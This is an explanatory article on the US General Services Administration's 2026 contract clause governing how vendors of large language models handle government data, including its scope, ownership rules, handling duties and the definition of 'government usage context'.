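# The US General Services Administration's 2026 contract clause for buying AI

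## The clause, the agency behind it and its three versions

On 28 September 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the rest of the federal government to buy from, issued a standard contract clause for large language models (LLMs). LLMs are generative AI models, trained on large datasets, that answer prompts in natural language. Clause 552.239-7001 is titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". It sets out what a vendor may do with the data that agencies put into an LLM and get back from it, what the vendor's own suppliers must accept, what the government may test, and what happens when a vendor breaks the terms. GSA's buyers could use the clause from the day it was issued, and since 19 October 2026 they have had to include it in new solicitations (invitations to companies to make an offer) for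 purchases within its scope.

*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), a report for the federal technology news site FedScoop, called the clause "long-awaited". GSA published a first draft on 6 March and planned to put it in contracts within weeks. After companies objected, GSA rewrote the text and asked for comments again, and for more than half a year vendors could not tell which terms they would have to sign. *1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns* (Ramish and Colson, 2026) described the March draft as the first acquisition regulation clause to deal specifically with AI systems, so vendors also had no older model to go by.

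### GSA and the Multiple Award Schedule

Congress created GSA in 1949 to take over purchasing and office space from agencies that had each arranged their own, and it still does both jobs. Its best-known purchasing program is the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that contractors also call the GSA Schedule or the Federal Supply Schedule. A company that wants to sell through it makes an offer to GSA, settles prices and terms once, and receives a long-running contract that commits the government to buy almost nothing. Agencies then place orders under that contract when they need the company's products.

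The order includes the terms that GSA negotiated. This saves agencies time, and it means that a paragraph GSA adds to Schedule contracts also applies to purchases by departments that GSA does not run. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reported in the summer that GSA also intended the clause for its Governmentwide Acquisition Contracts, through which agencies buy information technology, and for OASIS+, its family of contracts for professional services.

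GSA revises the Schedule's terms in numbered rounds called refreshes. Each refresh changes the standing solicitation, which governs new contractors, and GSA then sends existing contractors a "mass modification", an identical amendment for all of them to accept. Ahead of Refresh 31, in the spring of 2026, PilieroMazza's *GSA MAS Refresh 31* advised contractors to be ready to accept the modification within 60 days of its issue. Contractors do not negotiate the wording individually, so a draft clause in a refresh notice is much closer to a binding term than the notice's informality suggests. GSA published the first version of the AI clause in such a notice.

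Federal contracts consist largely of clauses, which are numbered standard paragraphs whose wording comes from a regulation rather than from the two parties. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) supplies clauses for the whole government, and individual agencies add supplements to it. GSA's supplement is the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR), which uses the FAR's numbering with a 5 in front. In the number 552.239-7001, 552 is the part that contains the texts of clauses, as part 52 does in the FAR. The 39 refers to the part on information technology, and the 70 marks a rule with no counterpart in the FAR.

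Every clause also has a prescription, a separate instruction on when to insert it. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), opened with a one-sentence prescription requiring the clause in solicitations and contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a phrase GSA did not define.

A contracting officer acts on a prescription and has the authority to sign, change and end a government contract. A manager who wants a chatbot for an office cannot buy one, or waive a clause, without a contracting officer. A Schedule purchase by another department usually involves two contracting officers, one at GSA for the underlying contract and one at the department for the order. The March draft required vendors to send several of their notices to the ordering department's officer.

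The other party is the prime contractor, which holds the contract with the government and answers for its subcontractors. In AI sales, this is often not the company that trained the model. A reseller or systems integrator may hold the Schedule contract, while the model comes from a developer that has no contract with the government. Contract duties can still reach the developer through flowdown, in which the main contract requires the prime contractor to write the same duties into its subcontracts. Whether a developer would agree to such a subcontract was a recurring question in both rounds of comment.

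### Class deviations

A change to the GSAR normally begins as a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and binds contractors only after the agency takes comments and publishes a final rule. With a class deviation, the agency approves a departure from its own regulation for a whole class of contracts, starts using the new text, and conducts the formal rulemaking later.

GSA issued the clause on 28 September by updating a memorandum, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Jeffrey Koses, 2026), which sets out how its deviations take effect. GSA's buying offices may use new wording immediately and must begin using it by a stated date, which for the clause was 19 October. For open solicitations and signed contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to add the new wording. Under the regulation, adding it to a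 signed contract requires "appropriate consideration", the legal term for giving the other side something of value in return. New wording stays in force until GSA rescinds it or incorporates it into the GSAR.

In practice, the clause has much the same force in a contract as a finished regulation would, although it has not gone through the formal rulemaking that normally comes first. Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that GSA still plans a rulemaking with a public comment period but had set no dates for it by early October.

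Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, had first signed the memorandum on 15 January 2026, for a purpose that had little to do with AI. Executive Order 14275 of April 2025, "Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement", had called for shorter procurement rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, then told agencies to minimise rules that lacked a basis in statute or executive order, were not essential to sound procurement, or did not fit the parallel rewriting of the FAR. On the web page for its own overhaul, GSA promised deviations throughout fiscal year 2026. The AI clause came out on 28 September, two days before that year ended.

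A long set of new duties thus entered the GSAR through an effort to cut it down. According to Alston & Bird, commenters objected in July that the initiative ran counter to an overhaul that was supposed to remove requirements without a statutory basis. Under Koses's memorandum, however, a deviation may add language that an executive order or an OMB memorandum requires. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of the clause the White House had required.

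### The instructions behind the clause

The main instruction was OMB memorandum M-25-22, "Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government", which directed agencies to include certain terms in their contracts for AI systems and services. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the March draft to that memorandum. As examples, it cites OMB's call for terms against vendor lock-in, where a customer cannot leave a supplier without losing data or rebuilding systems, and its general policy of buying American and maximising the use of AI products developed and produced in the United States.

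OMB memorandum M-25-22 binds agencies, but a company owes the government only what its contract and the law require, so the memorandum's requirements had to be written into contracts. Each agency could have drafted its own wording. GSA instead wrote one text for the Schedule, which offered the agencies that order through it a common version and spared vendors a different set of AI terms from every customer.

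In the March draft, GSA also relied on M-25-22's companion, M-25-21, which requires agencies to complete impact assessments of AI they use, and on a July 2025 executive order against ideological bias in LLMs.

GSA followed these instructions more closely in some provisions than in others. It went further than OMB on sourcing. M-25-22 contained a policy of maximising American AI, while the March draft prohibited foreign AI systems and components. By June GSA had replaced the prohibition with a duty to maximise the use of LLMs from companies incorporated in the United States, which is much nearer to OMB's wording. At least that part of the March draft was therefore GSA's choice rather than a White House requirement, and the commenters who complained of unnecessary regulation had a fair point about it. Their complaint was weaker on lock-in, because M-25-22 explicitly called for contract terms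 to address it.

### From the March draft to the issued text

GSA published three versions under the same clause number.

| Version | Date | Title | Kind of AI covered | How GSA published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March draft | 6 March 2026 | Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems | AI systems of every kind | Attachment to an advance notice of Schedule Refresh 31 |
| June draft | 17 June 2026 | Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems (LLMs) | Large language models | Federal Register, as a proposal with a request for comments |
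| The clause | 28 September 2026; mandatory from 19 October | Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems | Large language models | Class deviation, through memorandum RGO-2026-01 |

The March draft was nine pages long. GSA posted it on Interact, its website for notices to contractors, and gave them two weeks, until 20 March, to respond. GSA planned to add the clause to all new and existing Schedule contracts through Refresh 31, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Contractors expected that refresh in late March or April, so a vendor could have first read the clause in early March and been asked to accept it the following month.

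The procedure also drew complaints. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), another law firm's alert, pointed out that GSA had used the comment process for Schedule refreshes instead of traditional notice-and-comment rulemaking. The distinction matters legally because a federal statute, 41 U.S.C. 1707, requires agencies to publish certain procurement rules in the Federal Register for public comment, and GSA repeats that requirement in the GSAR. A refresh notice on a contractor website reaches companies that already follow the Schedule, but it is much less likely to reach a civil-liberties group or a model developer that sells to the government only through others.

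After companies asked for more time, GSA announced on 19 March, one day before the deadline, that it would keep the clause out of Refresh 31, accept comments until 3 April and consider the clause for Refresh 32. iQuasar's *Draft* (2026), a page for Schedule contractors, reproduces the notice. The extension doubled the comment period to four weeks. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) later summed up the objections to the draft as its breadth, its ban on foreign AI components (including open-source data and research), the unlimited licence it gave the government, and GSA's reliance on informal rulemaking. *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), from the market-research service GovWin, said that some might trace parts of the draft to the government's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic.

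Some sources date this first draft to January or February, and GSA is responsible for much of the confusion. The clause text in the March draft is labeled "(FEB 2026)", although GSA did not release it until 6 March. When GSA published the June draft, it referred to an initial version released in January 2026. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) repeated that date, as did Alston & Bird. GSA may have had a text by January, but a dated notice and a posted document support the March date. Law firms that follow GSA closely also treated the clause as new on 6 March. Sheppard Mullin called it "surprising", which suggests that contractors had not been reading it since January.

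GSA published the second draft in the Federal Register on 17 June as the eight-page *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). Comments were due by 3 August, which gave commenters nearly seven weeks, compared with the two first offered in the March notice. The main change, reflected in the new title, was that GSA limited the clause to LLMs, and to cases in which an LLM would process government data.

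The Federal Register filed the June draft as a proposed rule, and lawyers commonly called it one. GSA described it more loosely, as a draft on which it wanted feedback before future action. It gave "deviation and/or formal rulemaking" as examples of that action, which left open the route it took in September. A company that read "proposed rule" and expected a final rule to be many months away would have misjudged the timetable, despite the warning in the notice.

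GSA asked commenters five questions. It asked whether the narrower prescription had addressed earlier complaints about scope, and whether the requirements on data ownership and contractor accountability were clear. On the supply chain, it asked whether the draft properly separated the roles of the companies that develop, host, adapt and deliver an LLM, and whether contractors understood how to carry out the flowdowns. The last question was about foreign ownership, specifically changes to an LLM that could covertly affect government data or decisions while the company named in the contract stayed the same.

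On 14 July GSA held a public listening session for trade associations, companies, academics and individual practitioners. Officials asked for specific suggestions they could act on. According to Alston & Bird, speakers discussed data ownership, compatibility with ordinary commercial licences, the provisions on bias, open-source models, scope and human oversight. The officials replied that the draft improved on the first but was not final, and that the main difficulty was deciding who in a long and fast-changing supply chain should be responsible for each obligation. They also asked for written comments that included specific costs.

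At least one suggestion from that day seems to have gone into the clause. Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, proposed a three-part test for deciding which records of the government's use of an LLM deserve protection. GSA's September text contains a definition that uses nearly the same criteria, as Will observed.

The docket held five written comments at the end of June and more than 75 by the end of the summer. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) named Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with serious objections. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Among civil-liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology signed a joint letter.

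GSA issued the clause eight weeks after the deadline. It does not plan to post a line-by-line comparison with the old regulation, and in the memorandum Koses encouraged readers to use AI tools to compare the texts. Reporters and law firms have therefore done much of the work of tracing what changed between June and September. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, published on 13 October, lists the differences and reports GSA's plan to add the clause to the Schedule through Refresh 34 in November, three rounds later than it had first intended.

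A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency had been "highly collaborative throughout this rulemaking process". Several critics of the drafts said the text had improved. Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, called it "a significant improvement from prior draft versions". Ross Nodurft, executive director of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, also saw many improvements, but said several areas could still make it harder for technology companies to take part in the public-sector market.

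## Which contracts the clause covers

The clause applies when a government purchase meets three conditions, listed in Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. First, the product must be an LLM, a generative assistant, a chatbot, an agentic system (software in which an LLM carries out a task in several steps, for example by operating other programs), an LLM-enabled document or productivity tool, or something similar. Second, LLM functionality must be a material feature of the product. Third, government data must go into the model or come out of it. Government data broadly means what the government submits to the LLM and what the LLM produces for it.

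The data condition excludes very little, because even a question an employee types into a chatbot is something the government has submitted. Most disagreements will probably be about what the government is buying and whether the LLM is a material feature of it. GSA added several definitions in September, but "material feature" is not among the five new terms Wiley lists.

The grammar also leaves some doubt about which products the words about a material feature limit. In Wiley's rendering, those words come at the end of the list, directly after "similar systems". If they limit only that catch-all, the clause covers any document tool with an LLM in it, however small a part the LLM plays. But the same phrase contains the condition about government data, which has to apply to everything on the list because the clause would serve no purpose without government data. It makes more sense to read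 both conditions as applying to every product.

The clause does not protect an agency that buys AI without a language model, such as software that only finds cracks in photographs of bridges. It also does not protect a department that buys a chatbot on its own contract instead of through GSA, so that department has to write its own terms.

### When the clause drops away

Lawyers call the clause "self-deleting" because it stays in the contract but has no effect unless the facts that trigger it are present. Nobody has to strike it out or sign an amendment. This suits the Schedule, where one standing contract can cover years of orders for different things and GSA cannot know in advance which orders will involve an LLM.

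The clause does not apply when a contractor uses an LLM only within its own internal systems. Will reported that this exception is unavailable if the contractor delivers the tool to the government or gives the government access to it, or if the contracting officer identifies the use as one that the clause covers. An agency can therefore extend the clause to a contractor's internal use, for instance because the work involves sensitive records. A contractor that relies on the general wording without checking the solicitation for such an instruction could wrongly assume that its use is exempt.

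The clause also does not apply to a product that contains an LLM if the purchase does not require the LLM functionality, the government does not access it, and it does not process government data.

Self-deletion shifts some of the work of deciding whether the clause applies from the government to the contractor. Under an ordinary prescription, the contracting officer decides at the outset whether a clause belongs in a contract. A self-deleting clause may be in the contract regardless, so the contractor has to work out for each order whether it is in force. A contractor that wrongly concludes it is not will be in breach of the clause.

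### How the scope moved

| Version | What triggers the clause | A contractor's own use of AI | AI inside everyday office software |
|---|---|---|---|
| March draft | A contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Covered | Exempt, through a definition in a statute |
| June draft | An LLM will process government data | Covered, unless the LLM is incidental | Exempt, if the software is a "common commercial product" |
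| The clause | The government buys a product with an LLM as a material feature, and government data goes in or comes out | Exempt, unless the contracting officer identifies otherwise | Covered, if the LLM is a material feature |

GSA did not define "capabilities" in the March draft, but it defined an AI system by reference to the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. That statute's definition excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation. The draft therefore exempted everyday software, but readers had to look up the statute to find the exemption. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* described the draft as covering both AI that a contractor provided to the government and AI that it only used in doing the work.

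The Coalition for Government Procurement objected to both the vague trigger and the coverage of contractors' own tools in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*. The Coalition is an association of companies that sell commercial goods and services to the government, and its members account for a large share of sales through GSA contracts. It compared the draft with an early version of California's privacy rules, which critics feared would cover spreadsheets and calculators. California narrowed those rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

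The Coalition wanted GSA to limit the clause to AI systems that a contractor sells as a priced product on the Schedule. It suggested sorting AI into three tiers and applying the clause only to core use, meaning AI that directly produces the contract's outputs or makes decisions. The clause would not cover incidental use, meaning commercial tools with embedded AI, or supporting use, meaning custom workflows that help with the work but do not drive what the contractor delivers. As an alternative, the Coalition suggested that GSA could add the clause to individual orders for AI.

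In June GSA changed the clause to apply when government data "will be processed by a LLM". It exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products and put the statute's two examples in the instruction to contracting officers. It also exempted LLM functionality incidental to the primary purpose of the purchase. The draft still covered contractors that used LLMs in their work but did not sell them (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

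ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) welcomed the exemptions. But Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) wrote in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the limits of the exemptions were "not self-defining", and they expected disputes over the word "incidental". The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) urged GSA to clarify the scope further. The scope had also become more important to contractors, since by PilieroMazza's reading the June draft covered fewer of them but gave those it did cover more detailed and more enforceable duties.

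*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) contains the fullest criticism of the June scope. It is from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, the same association under a longer name. The Coalition pointed out that an LLM product often passes data through several stages, with other components parsing or cleaning a file before the model receives it. A contractor could not tell whether those stages counted as processing "by" the LLM. The Coalition also expected contracting officers to insert the clause as a precaution, especially in contracts that set terms for later, unspecified orders.

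The Coalition also found the exemptions unclear. GSA had not said when a commercial product becomes "common", or whether business software with an AI assistant qualified. The word "embedded" seemed to leave out products that send text to a model over the internet, although the risk is the same. Because GSA had given no objective criteria for "incidental", the Coalition thought contracting officers would apply the clause to contractors whose employees use an LLM to summarise documents or help with code.

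### Whether the new wording meets the objections

GSA's exemption for contractors' own tools is broader than the one the Coalition requested in March. Under the Coalition's tiers, the clause would have covered an LLM that writes a report an agency has paid for, because that is a core use. The issued text exempts the LLM while it stays on the contractor's own systems. The Coalition's August request was closer to the issued text. The Coalition wanted to exclude AI tools used to produce a professional-services deliverable, provided that the contract did not require an AI capability and the government had not specified an AI tool.

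GSA only partly addressed the objection to "processed by". The new condition is that government data is submitted to the LLM or produced by it, which is close to the Coalition's proposal to count only data submitted directly to the component that runs the model. A separate program that strips the formatting from a file would no longer trigger the clause by itself. However, under the self-deletion wording, the clause still stays in force if the product's LLM functionality processes government data. "Functionality" could include the steps around the model, so the same objection may apply to that wording.

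To keep contracting officers from inserting the clause just as a precaution, the Coalition wanted them to document, before using it, a finding that an LLM would process government data. Self-deletion instead reduces the harm of an unnecessary clause by giving it no effect, but this also gives contracting officers less reason to think hard before inserting it.

GSA moved away from the industry's position on everyday software. The Coalition had proposed exempting LLMs used with, integrated into or embedded in any "commercial product" as the FAR defines it, and the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group for business software makers, also asked for a wider exception. GSA put document and productivity tools on the list of covered products. It had a reasonable case. The FAR's definition includes most things that companies sell to the public or to each other, so the Coalition's version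 would have exempted much of the LLM market. Pasting a personnel file into a word processor's assistant also exposes the same information as pasting it into a chatbot.

The change removes the uncertainty about "embedded", because the new test doesn't depend on where the model runs. The uncertainty about "incidental" remains in another form, because contractors and contracting officers now have to judge what is "material".

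### Four purchases

The simplest case is an agency that subscribes to a chatbot for its staff. The clause applies because a chatbot is on the list, the LLM is the whole product, and the first question an employee types is government data.

The June draft's example of software that GSA meant to exempt was a word processor with an AI assistant. Under the issued text, the clause will usually apply to such software if staff can use the assistant. The vendor could still argue that the LLM is not a material feature, and might succeed if the tool only suggests the next word. The argument is much weaker for an assistant that drafts and summarises whole documents, particularly if the vendor charges extra for it or the agency asked for it in the solicitation.

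The clause does not apply when a consultancy uses an LLM on its own systems to draft a report for an agency, because the agency is buying the report rather than the LLM. It does apply if the consultancy gives officials a login to the tool or if the contracting officer has identified this use as covered. Otherwise, the clause does not restrict what happens to agency documents that the consultancy puts into an LLM, although other confidentiality terms in the contract may apply.

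The exclusion of contractors' internal use is the weakest point of the new scope. A consultancy could run thousands of sensitive case files through a model without being covered by the clause, while a chatbot that an agency uses to edit invitations is covered. ACT had suggested tying the clause to the amount and sensitivity of the government data involved, which would have fixed this mismatch. The issued text instead relies on the contracting officer's power to bring internal use back under the clause, which works only if an official sees the problem in time.

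The clause can apply to software with an AI feature that the agency does not use. Suppose a case-management system has a button that summarises a file. The clause does not apply if the agency did not ask for the button and nobody presses it. It does apply if the solicitation required the feature, even if staff ignore it. It also applies if the software summarises every new file automatically, because the LLM is then processing government data whether or not anyone reads the result. If an employee starts using the button eight months into the contract, the vendor may suddenly have duties that it has not arranged for its suppliers to meet. A cautious vendor would either switch the feature off for government customers or comply from the first day.

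### A document assistant on a $4 million order

An invented example makes the later parts of the clause easier to follow. A reseller holds a Schedule contract, and an agency places a $4 million order under it for a document assistant. Staff upload case files, and the assistant summarises them and drafts replies to letters. A second company developed the model it is built on, and a third company hosts the assistant.

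The clause applies to this order because the agency is buying an LLM-enabled document tool that would be of little use without the LLM, and government data goes into the tool as case files and comes out as summaries and drafts. As prime contractor, the reseller is responsible to the agency for the whole clause, including duties that only the developer or the hosting company can carry out, so it has to secure their cooperation through flowdown.

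## What vendors may do with government data

In the hypothetical $4 million order for a document assistant, the case files that staff upload are government data, and so are the summaries and draft replies they get back. The assistant also automatically generates usage records, such as a log of which office used it and when. Vendors want to keep and study these logs. Whether the clause allows them to do so depends on a few definitions that GSA was still rewriting in September.

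### Inputs, outputs and background data

Government data consists of data inputs and data outputs. According to Alston & Bird, the June draft defined these to cover everything that the government submits to the LLM and everything that the LLM generates in performing the contract. The draft's examples, according to Jenner & Block, included metadata (information about a file or message, such as its author and date) and synthetic data (artificial data that a model generates to resemble real data). Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) warned that the term "government data" covers more than one might expect. For example, if an agency has the assistant invent fifty benefit claimants for a staff training course, those records are government data.

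In September, GSA kept both halves of the definition but narrowed what counts as outputs. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, outputs now exclude "technical system-level generated information", "underlying" background data and the proprietary data of third parties. The first of these presumably means data a system records about its own operation, such as processor load or an error code.

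Background data is the content a vendor brings to the job. In September GSA widened the definition to cover proprietary content, reference materials, knowledge bases and other intellectual property that "existed prior to, or was developed independently of" the contract. The "or" helps vendors considerably because it also covers content they develop independently during the contract. If the company behind the assistant adds letter templates to its library for all its customers while the agency's order is running, those templates are background data, but templates it writes because the agency ordered them are not.

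The wider definition addresses a concern that speakers raised at the July listening session, where they discussed outputs built on contractors' background data, according to Alston & Bird. Many LLM products use retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages to write its answer from. If the collection is a publisher's legal commentary, a good answer may mostly paraphrase it, and under the June draft the publisher could fear that the government would own that answer. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, asked GSA to exclude retrieval mechanisms and knowledge bases from the clause's scope. GSA named knowledge bases as background data, which protects the collection but doesn't exempt the product that searches it from the clause.

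The word "underlying" clearly protects the commentary itself, but it is less clear whether it protects three paragraphs of the commentary repeated in an answer, because the LLM generated that answer for the government. The sensible reading is that the agency owns the answer and can use it, while the publisher keeps its rights in the three paragraphs. Otherwise an agency could acquire the whole commentary by asking for it a page at a time. A vendor whose main asset is its content would still want the order to address long extracts explicitly.

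### Who owns what

Under the June draft, the government owned both government data and custom developments, according to PilieroMazza. Custom developments are roughly what a vendor builds or adapts for the government under the contract. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) noted that GSA's March definition of the term did not cover the vendor's background intellectual property. Vendors also kept their underlying systems and base models (general-purpose models before they are adapted for a customer) and licensed the government to use them during the contract, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

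Applied to the document assistant, the rules give this result:

| Item | Owner | Text that supports this |
|---|---|---|
| Case files that staff upload | Government | June draft |
| Summaries and draft replies | Government, except for background or third-party material underneath | June draft on ownership; the clause on the exceptions |
| The developer's base model | Developer | March draft |
| The vendor's existing template library | Vendor | June draft on protection; the clause on the wider definition |
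| A licensed legal commentary | Its publisher | The clause, which excludes it from outputs |
| A version of the model fine-tuned on the agency's files | Government | March draft |

The entry for the fine-tuned model is the most likely to cause disputes over ownership. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, here the agency's old letters, so that it picks up their style and format. Jenner & Block read the March draft as giving the government ownership of such models and leaving the vendor a limited licence. But a fine-tuned model consists mostly of the developer's base model, which the same draft left with the developer.

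How hard it is to reconcile the two depends on how the developer fine-tunes the model. A developer can leave the base model unchanged and train a small add-on file of extra parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). The agency can then own the add-on while the developer still owns the base model. If the developer adjusts the base model's own parameters instead, the changes the agency paid for are spread through billions of numbers, and no one can hand them over separately. Giving the agency the whole file would give it a working copy of the developer's most valuable property. Developers therefore have a good reason to offer government customers only the add-on method, or no fine-tuning at all.

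Ownership of custom developments also affects what a vendor can sell to others. If an engineer writes a tool that lets the assistant read an agency's unusual file format, and the government owns the tool, the vendor may need permission to offer it to other customers who use that format. Commercial software companies usually expect to reuse such work and set their prices on that assumption. The PSC welcomed the June draft for preserving contractors' ownership of their intellectual property and for narrowing the licence they had to grant, but it still asked GSA to narrow the provisions on who owns data and intellectual property. BSA wanted GSA to revise the allocation of ownership and licences together with the data definitions. It was right to link them, because the government owns more whenever the definition of "data outputs" is broadened.

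GSA's September changes help vendors more with identifiable content, such as a template library or a licensed database, than with improvements that arise from the work. A vendor can use dated copies to show that it developed a library independently, but it will find it much harder to show that an engineer who spent six months on an agency's files thought of a new feature independently of them.

### Handling duties, from first use to deletion

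The limit on access for hosting and support companies is the only handling duty below that comes from reporting on the issued text. The rest come from accounts of the March and June drafts, and GSA may have changed their wording in September.

Both drafts barred vendors from training on government data. According to Holland & Knight, the March draft prohibited vendors from using the data to train, fine-tune "or otherwise improve" an AI model for another customer or for any commercial purpose. Crowell & Moring and PilieroMazza found a training ban in the June draft, and PilieroMazza also listed a ban on commercial use. One technical reason for such a ban is that a model can memorise passages from its training text and repeat them to other users, and a developer cannot reliably remove one agency's files from a trained model.

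The March wording did not stop an agency from having a model trained on its own files for its own use. But "otherwise improve" covered more than training. For example, a vendor might collect the assistant's worst summaries of agency files and use them to test its next release. The vendor would not be training a model on the files, but it would be using them to improve a commercial product.

Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reported that the March draft also required vendors to keep government data logically separate from other customers' data. With logical separation, customers can share the same machines while software keeps their records apart, for instance by using separate encryption keys and search indexes. Physical separation would require machines reserved for the government, which costs far more. In a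 document assistant, a shared search index is a particular risk because a private company's question could bring up a passage from an agency's case file.

GSA's March draft also limited human review. It used the phrase "eyes off", meaning that, as a rule, machines process the data and the vendor's staff do not read it. PilieroMazza found limits on human access in the June draft as well. Such limits address a risk that a training ban does not, since an employee who reads a file about a pending prosecution can pass it on without using a model. They also remove a common way of finding out why an assistant gave a bad answer, which is to have someone read the conversation.

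The June draft prohibited vendors from passing government data to parties that the contract did not authorise, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. Read strictly, that would be difficult for almost any online service to comply with, because the company that sells the assistant rarely owns the computers it runs on. GSA addressed this in the issued text by allowing companies that provide cloud hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services to access government data, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, Will reported.

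That phrase limits both how much data a service company may see and what it may do with it. In the example order, the hosting company needs every case file because it has to store them all, but its staff do not need to open any. A support engineer investigating a failed upload may need only that file, or perhaps only its size and format. A security firm may scan the agency's traffic for attacks on the assistant, but it may not use what it finds in a threat-detection product for other customers, because the agency's contract does not require that. Some of these companies also count as subcontractors and take on duties of their own.

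PilieroMazza reported that the June draft required vendors to delete government data when the contract ended. An agency that wants its files back has to retrieve them before deletion, in a format that it or its next supplier can open. Deleting the uploaded files is simple, but backup copies, logs, and any model fine-tuned on the files are harder to deal with. The vendor has to delete logs only if they count as government data.

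### Government usage context

In September, GSA added a definition of "government usage context". According to Wiley's October alert, the term covers records that would not exist without the government's use of the LLM under the contract. The records must also, alone or together, reveal how the government works or reasonably support a material inference about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods.

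In a hypothetical case, an agency that inspects workplaces uses the document assistant, which comes with a library of equipment manuals and legal guides. The questions inspectors type are data inputs, so they are government data even without the new definition. The vendor also keeps an access log, which contains only the date, the office and the title of each document opened.

On 3 March the Cleveland office opens the manual for a forklift battery charger. Inspectors open manuals all day, so an outsider learns nothing from that entry. Two days later the Tampa office opens the same manual. On 6 March Cleveland opens a guide to preserving electrical evidence after a fire, and the following week Denver opens the charger manual. On 12 March someone at headquarters opens a guide to referring cases for criminal prosecution.

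Every one of these documents is public, and the log does not contain a word that an inspector wrote. But anyone who reads the five entries in order can guess that the agency is investigating fires caused by one company's charger, in at least three cities, and that it is considering a prosecution. Taking the definition piece by piece:

- The entries exist because the government used the LLM product under the contract. Without the inspectors there would be no log.
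- No entry reveals the investigation alone, but the definition covers records in the aggregate, so the vendor has to consider them together.
- The guess is a reasonable one. The same manual, an evidence guide and a prosecution guide within ten days are hard to explain otherwise.
- It concerns a nonpublic activity, and it is material: the manufacturer could destroy documents, and an investor could sell its shares.

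The five entries together are therefore government usage context. The entry of 3 March was harmless when the system wrote it and became sensitive nine days later because of something that happened in another office, so no filter can sort such records correctly when they are created. The vendor can either protect the whole log from the start or strip out the details that allow someone to connect the entries. Removing the name of the office would help a little, but removing the titles would help much more, because their sequence reveals a good deal even without the name.

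The definition also depends on what an outsider already knows. A reporter who has heard about one charger fire in Tampa would need only two of the entries. GSA's word "reasonably" presumably means vendors don't have to consider everything any reader might already know, but it doesn't specify how much they must consider.

Jessica Tillipman proposed a simpler test at the July listening session. According to Will, she suggested asking whether information is tied to the government's use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could work that out even if no single record reveals it. The answer is yes to all three for the inspectors' log. GSA's definition has a counterpart to each question and adds the alternative of a "material inference". This makes it broader, because a record need not reveal anything outright, but also narrower, because trivial guesses and guesses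 about public matters do not count. The word "material" helps vendors, who should not have to protect such obvious inferences from a log as that an agency's staff work on weekdays.

Tillipman told Will that she was "obviously thrilled" with the clearer treatment of usage data. She described a tension between protecting sensitive information and the risk of weakening the product or deterring vendors from government work. The new definition "helps clarify the line", she said, though "there's still a lot of work to do in this area". Her assessment seems fair. The definition explains why a log can be sensitive even when each entry is unremarkable, which a list of protected file types could not do, but it gives a vendor's engineers much less help in deciding what to switch off.

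### The dispute over usage records

Vendors use telemetry, the records that software sends back to its maker, to detect abuse, fix faults and decide what to improve. For example, the first sign of a stolen password may be an account that suddenly sends requests all night. Alston & Bird reported that speakers at the July session asked GSA not to count metadata and logs as government data. If a vendor had to handle every log line as government data, it might stop keeping logs that protect the agency.

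The government is concerned that the same records show what it is doing, as the inspectors' log does. The vendor's employees could see them, and so could anyone who broke into the vendor's systems. Sometimes the vendor itself should not see them. For example, an agency that enforces competition law may be investigating the company whose model its lawyers use, or one of that company's partners. Even a rise in the number of requests could then give the company useful information.

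Both sides are right about the facts, and much of the conflict goes away when the vendor's purposes for using the data are considered separately. Catching a stolen password and repairing a failed upload are part of providing the assistant to the agency. Using even protected records for those jobs fits the idea of access to the extent necessary for the contract, but using them to improve the product for other customers does not. Repairs that do both are difficult to classify. Most vendors run one version of their software, so when they fix a fault for the agency, they fix it for every customer.

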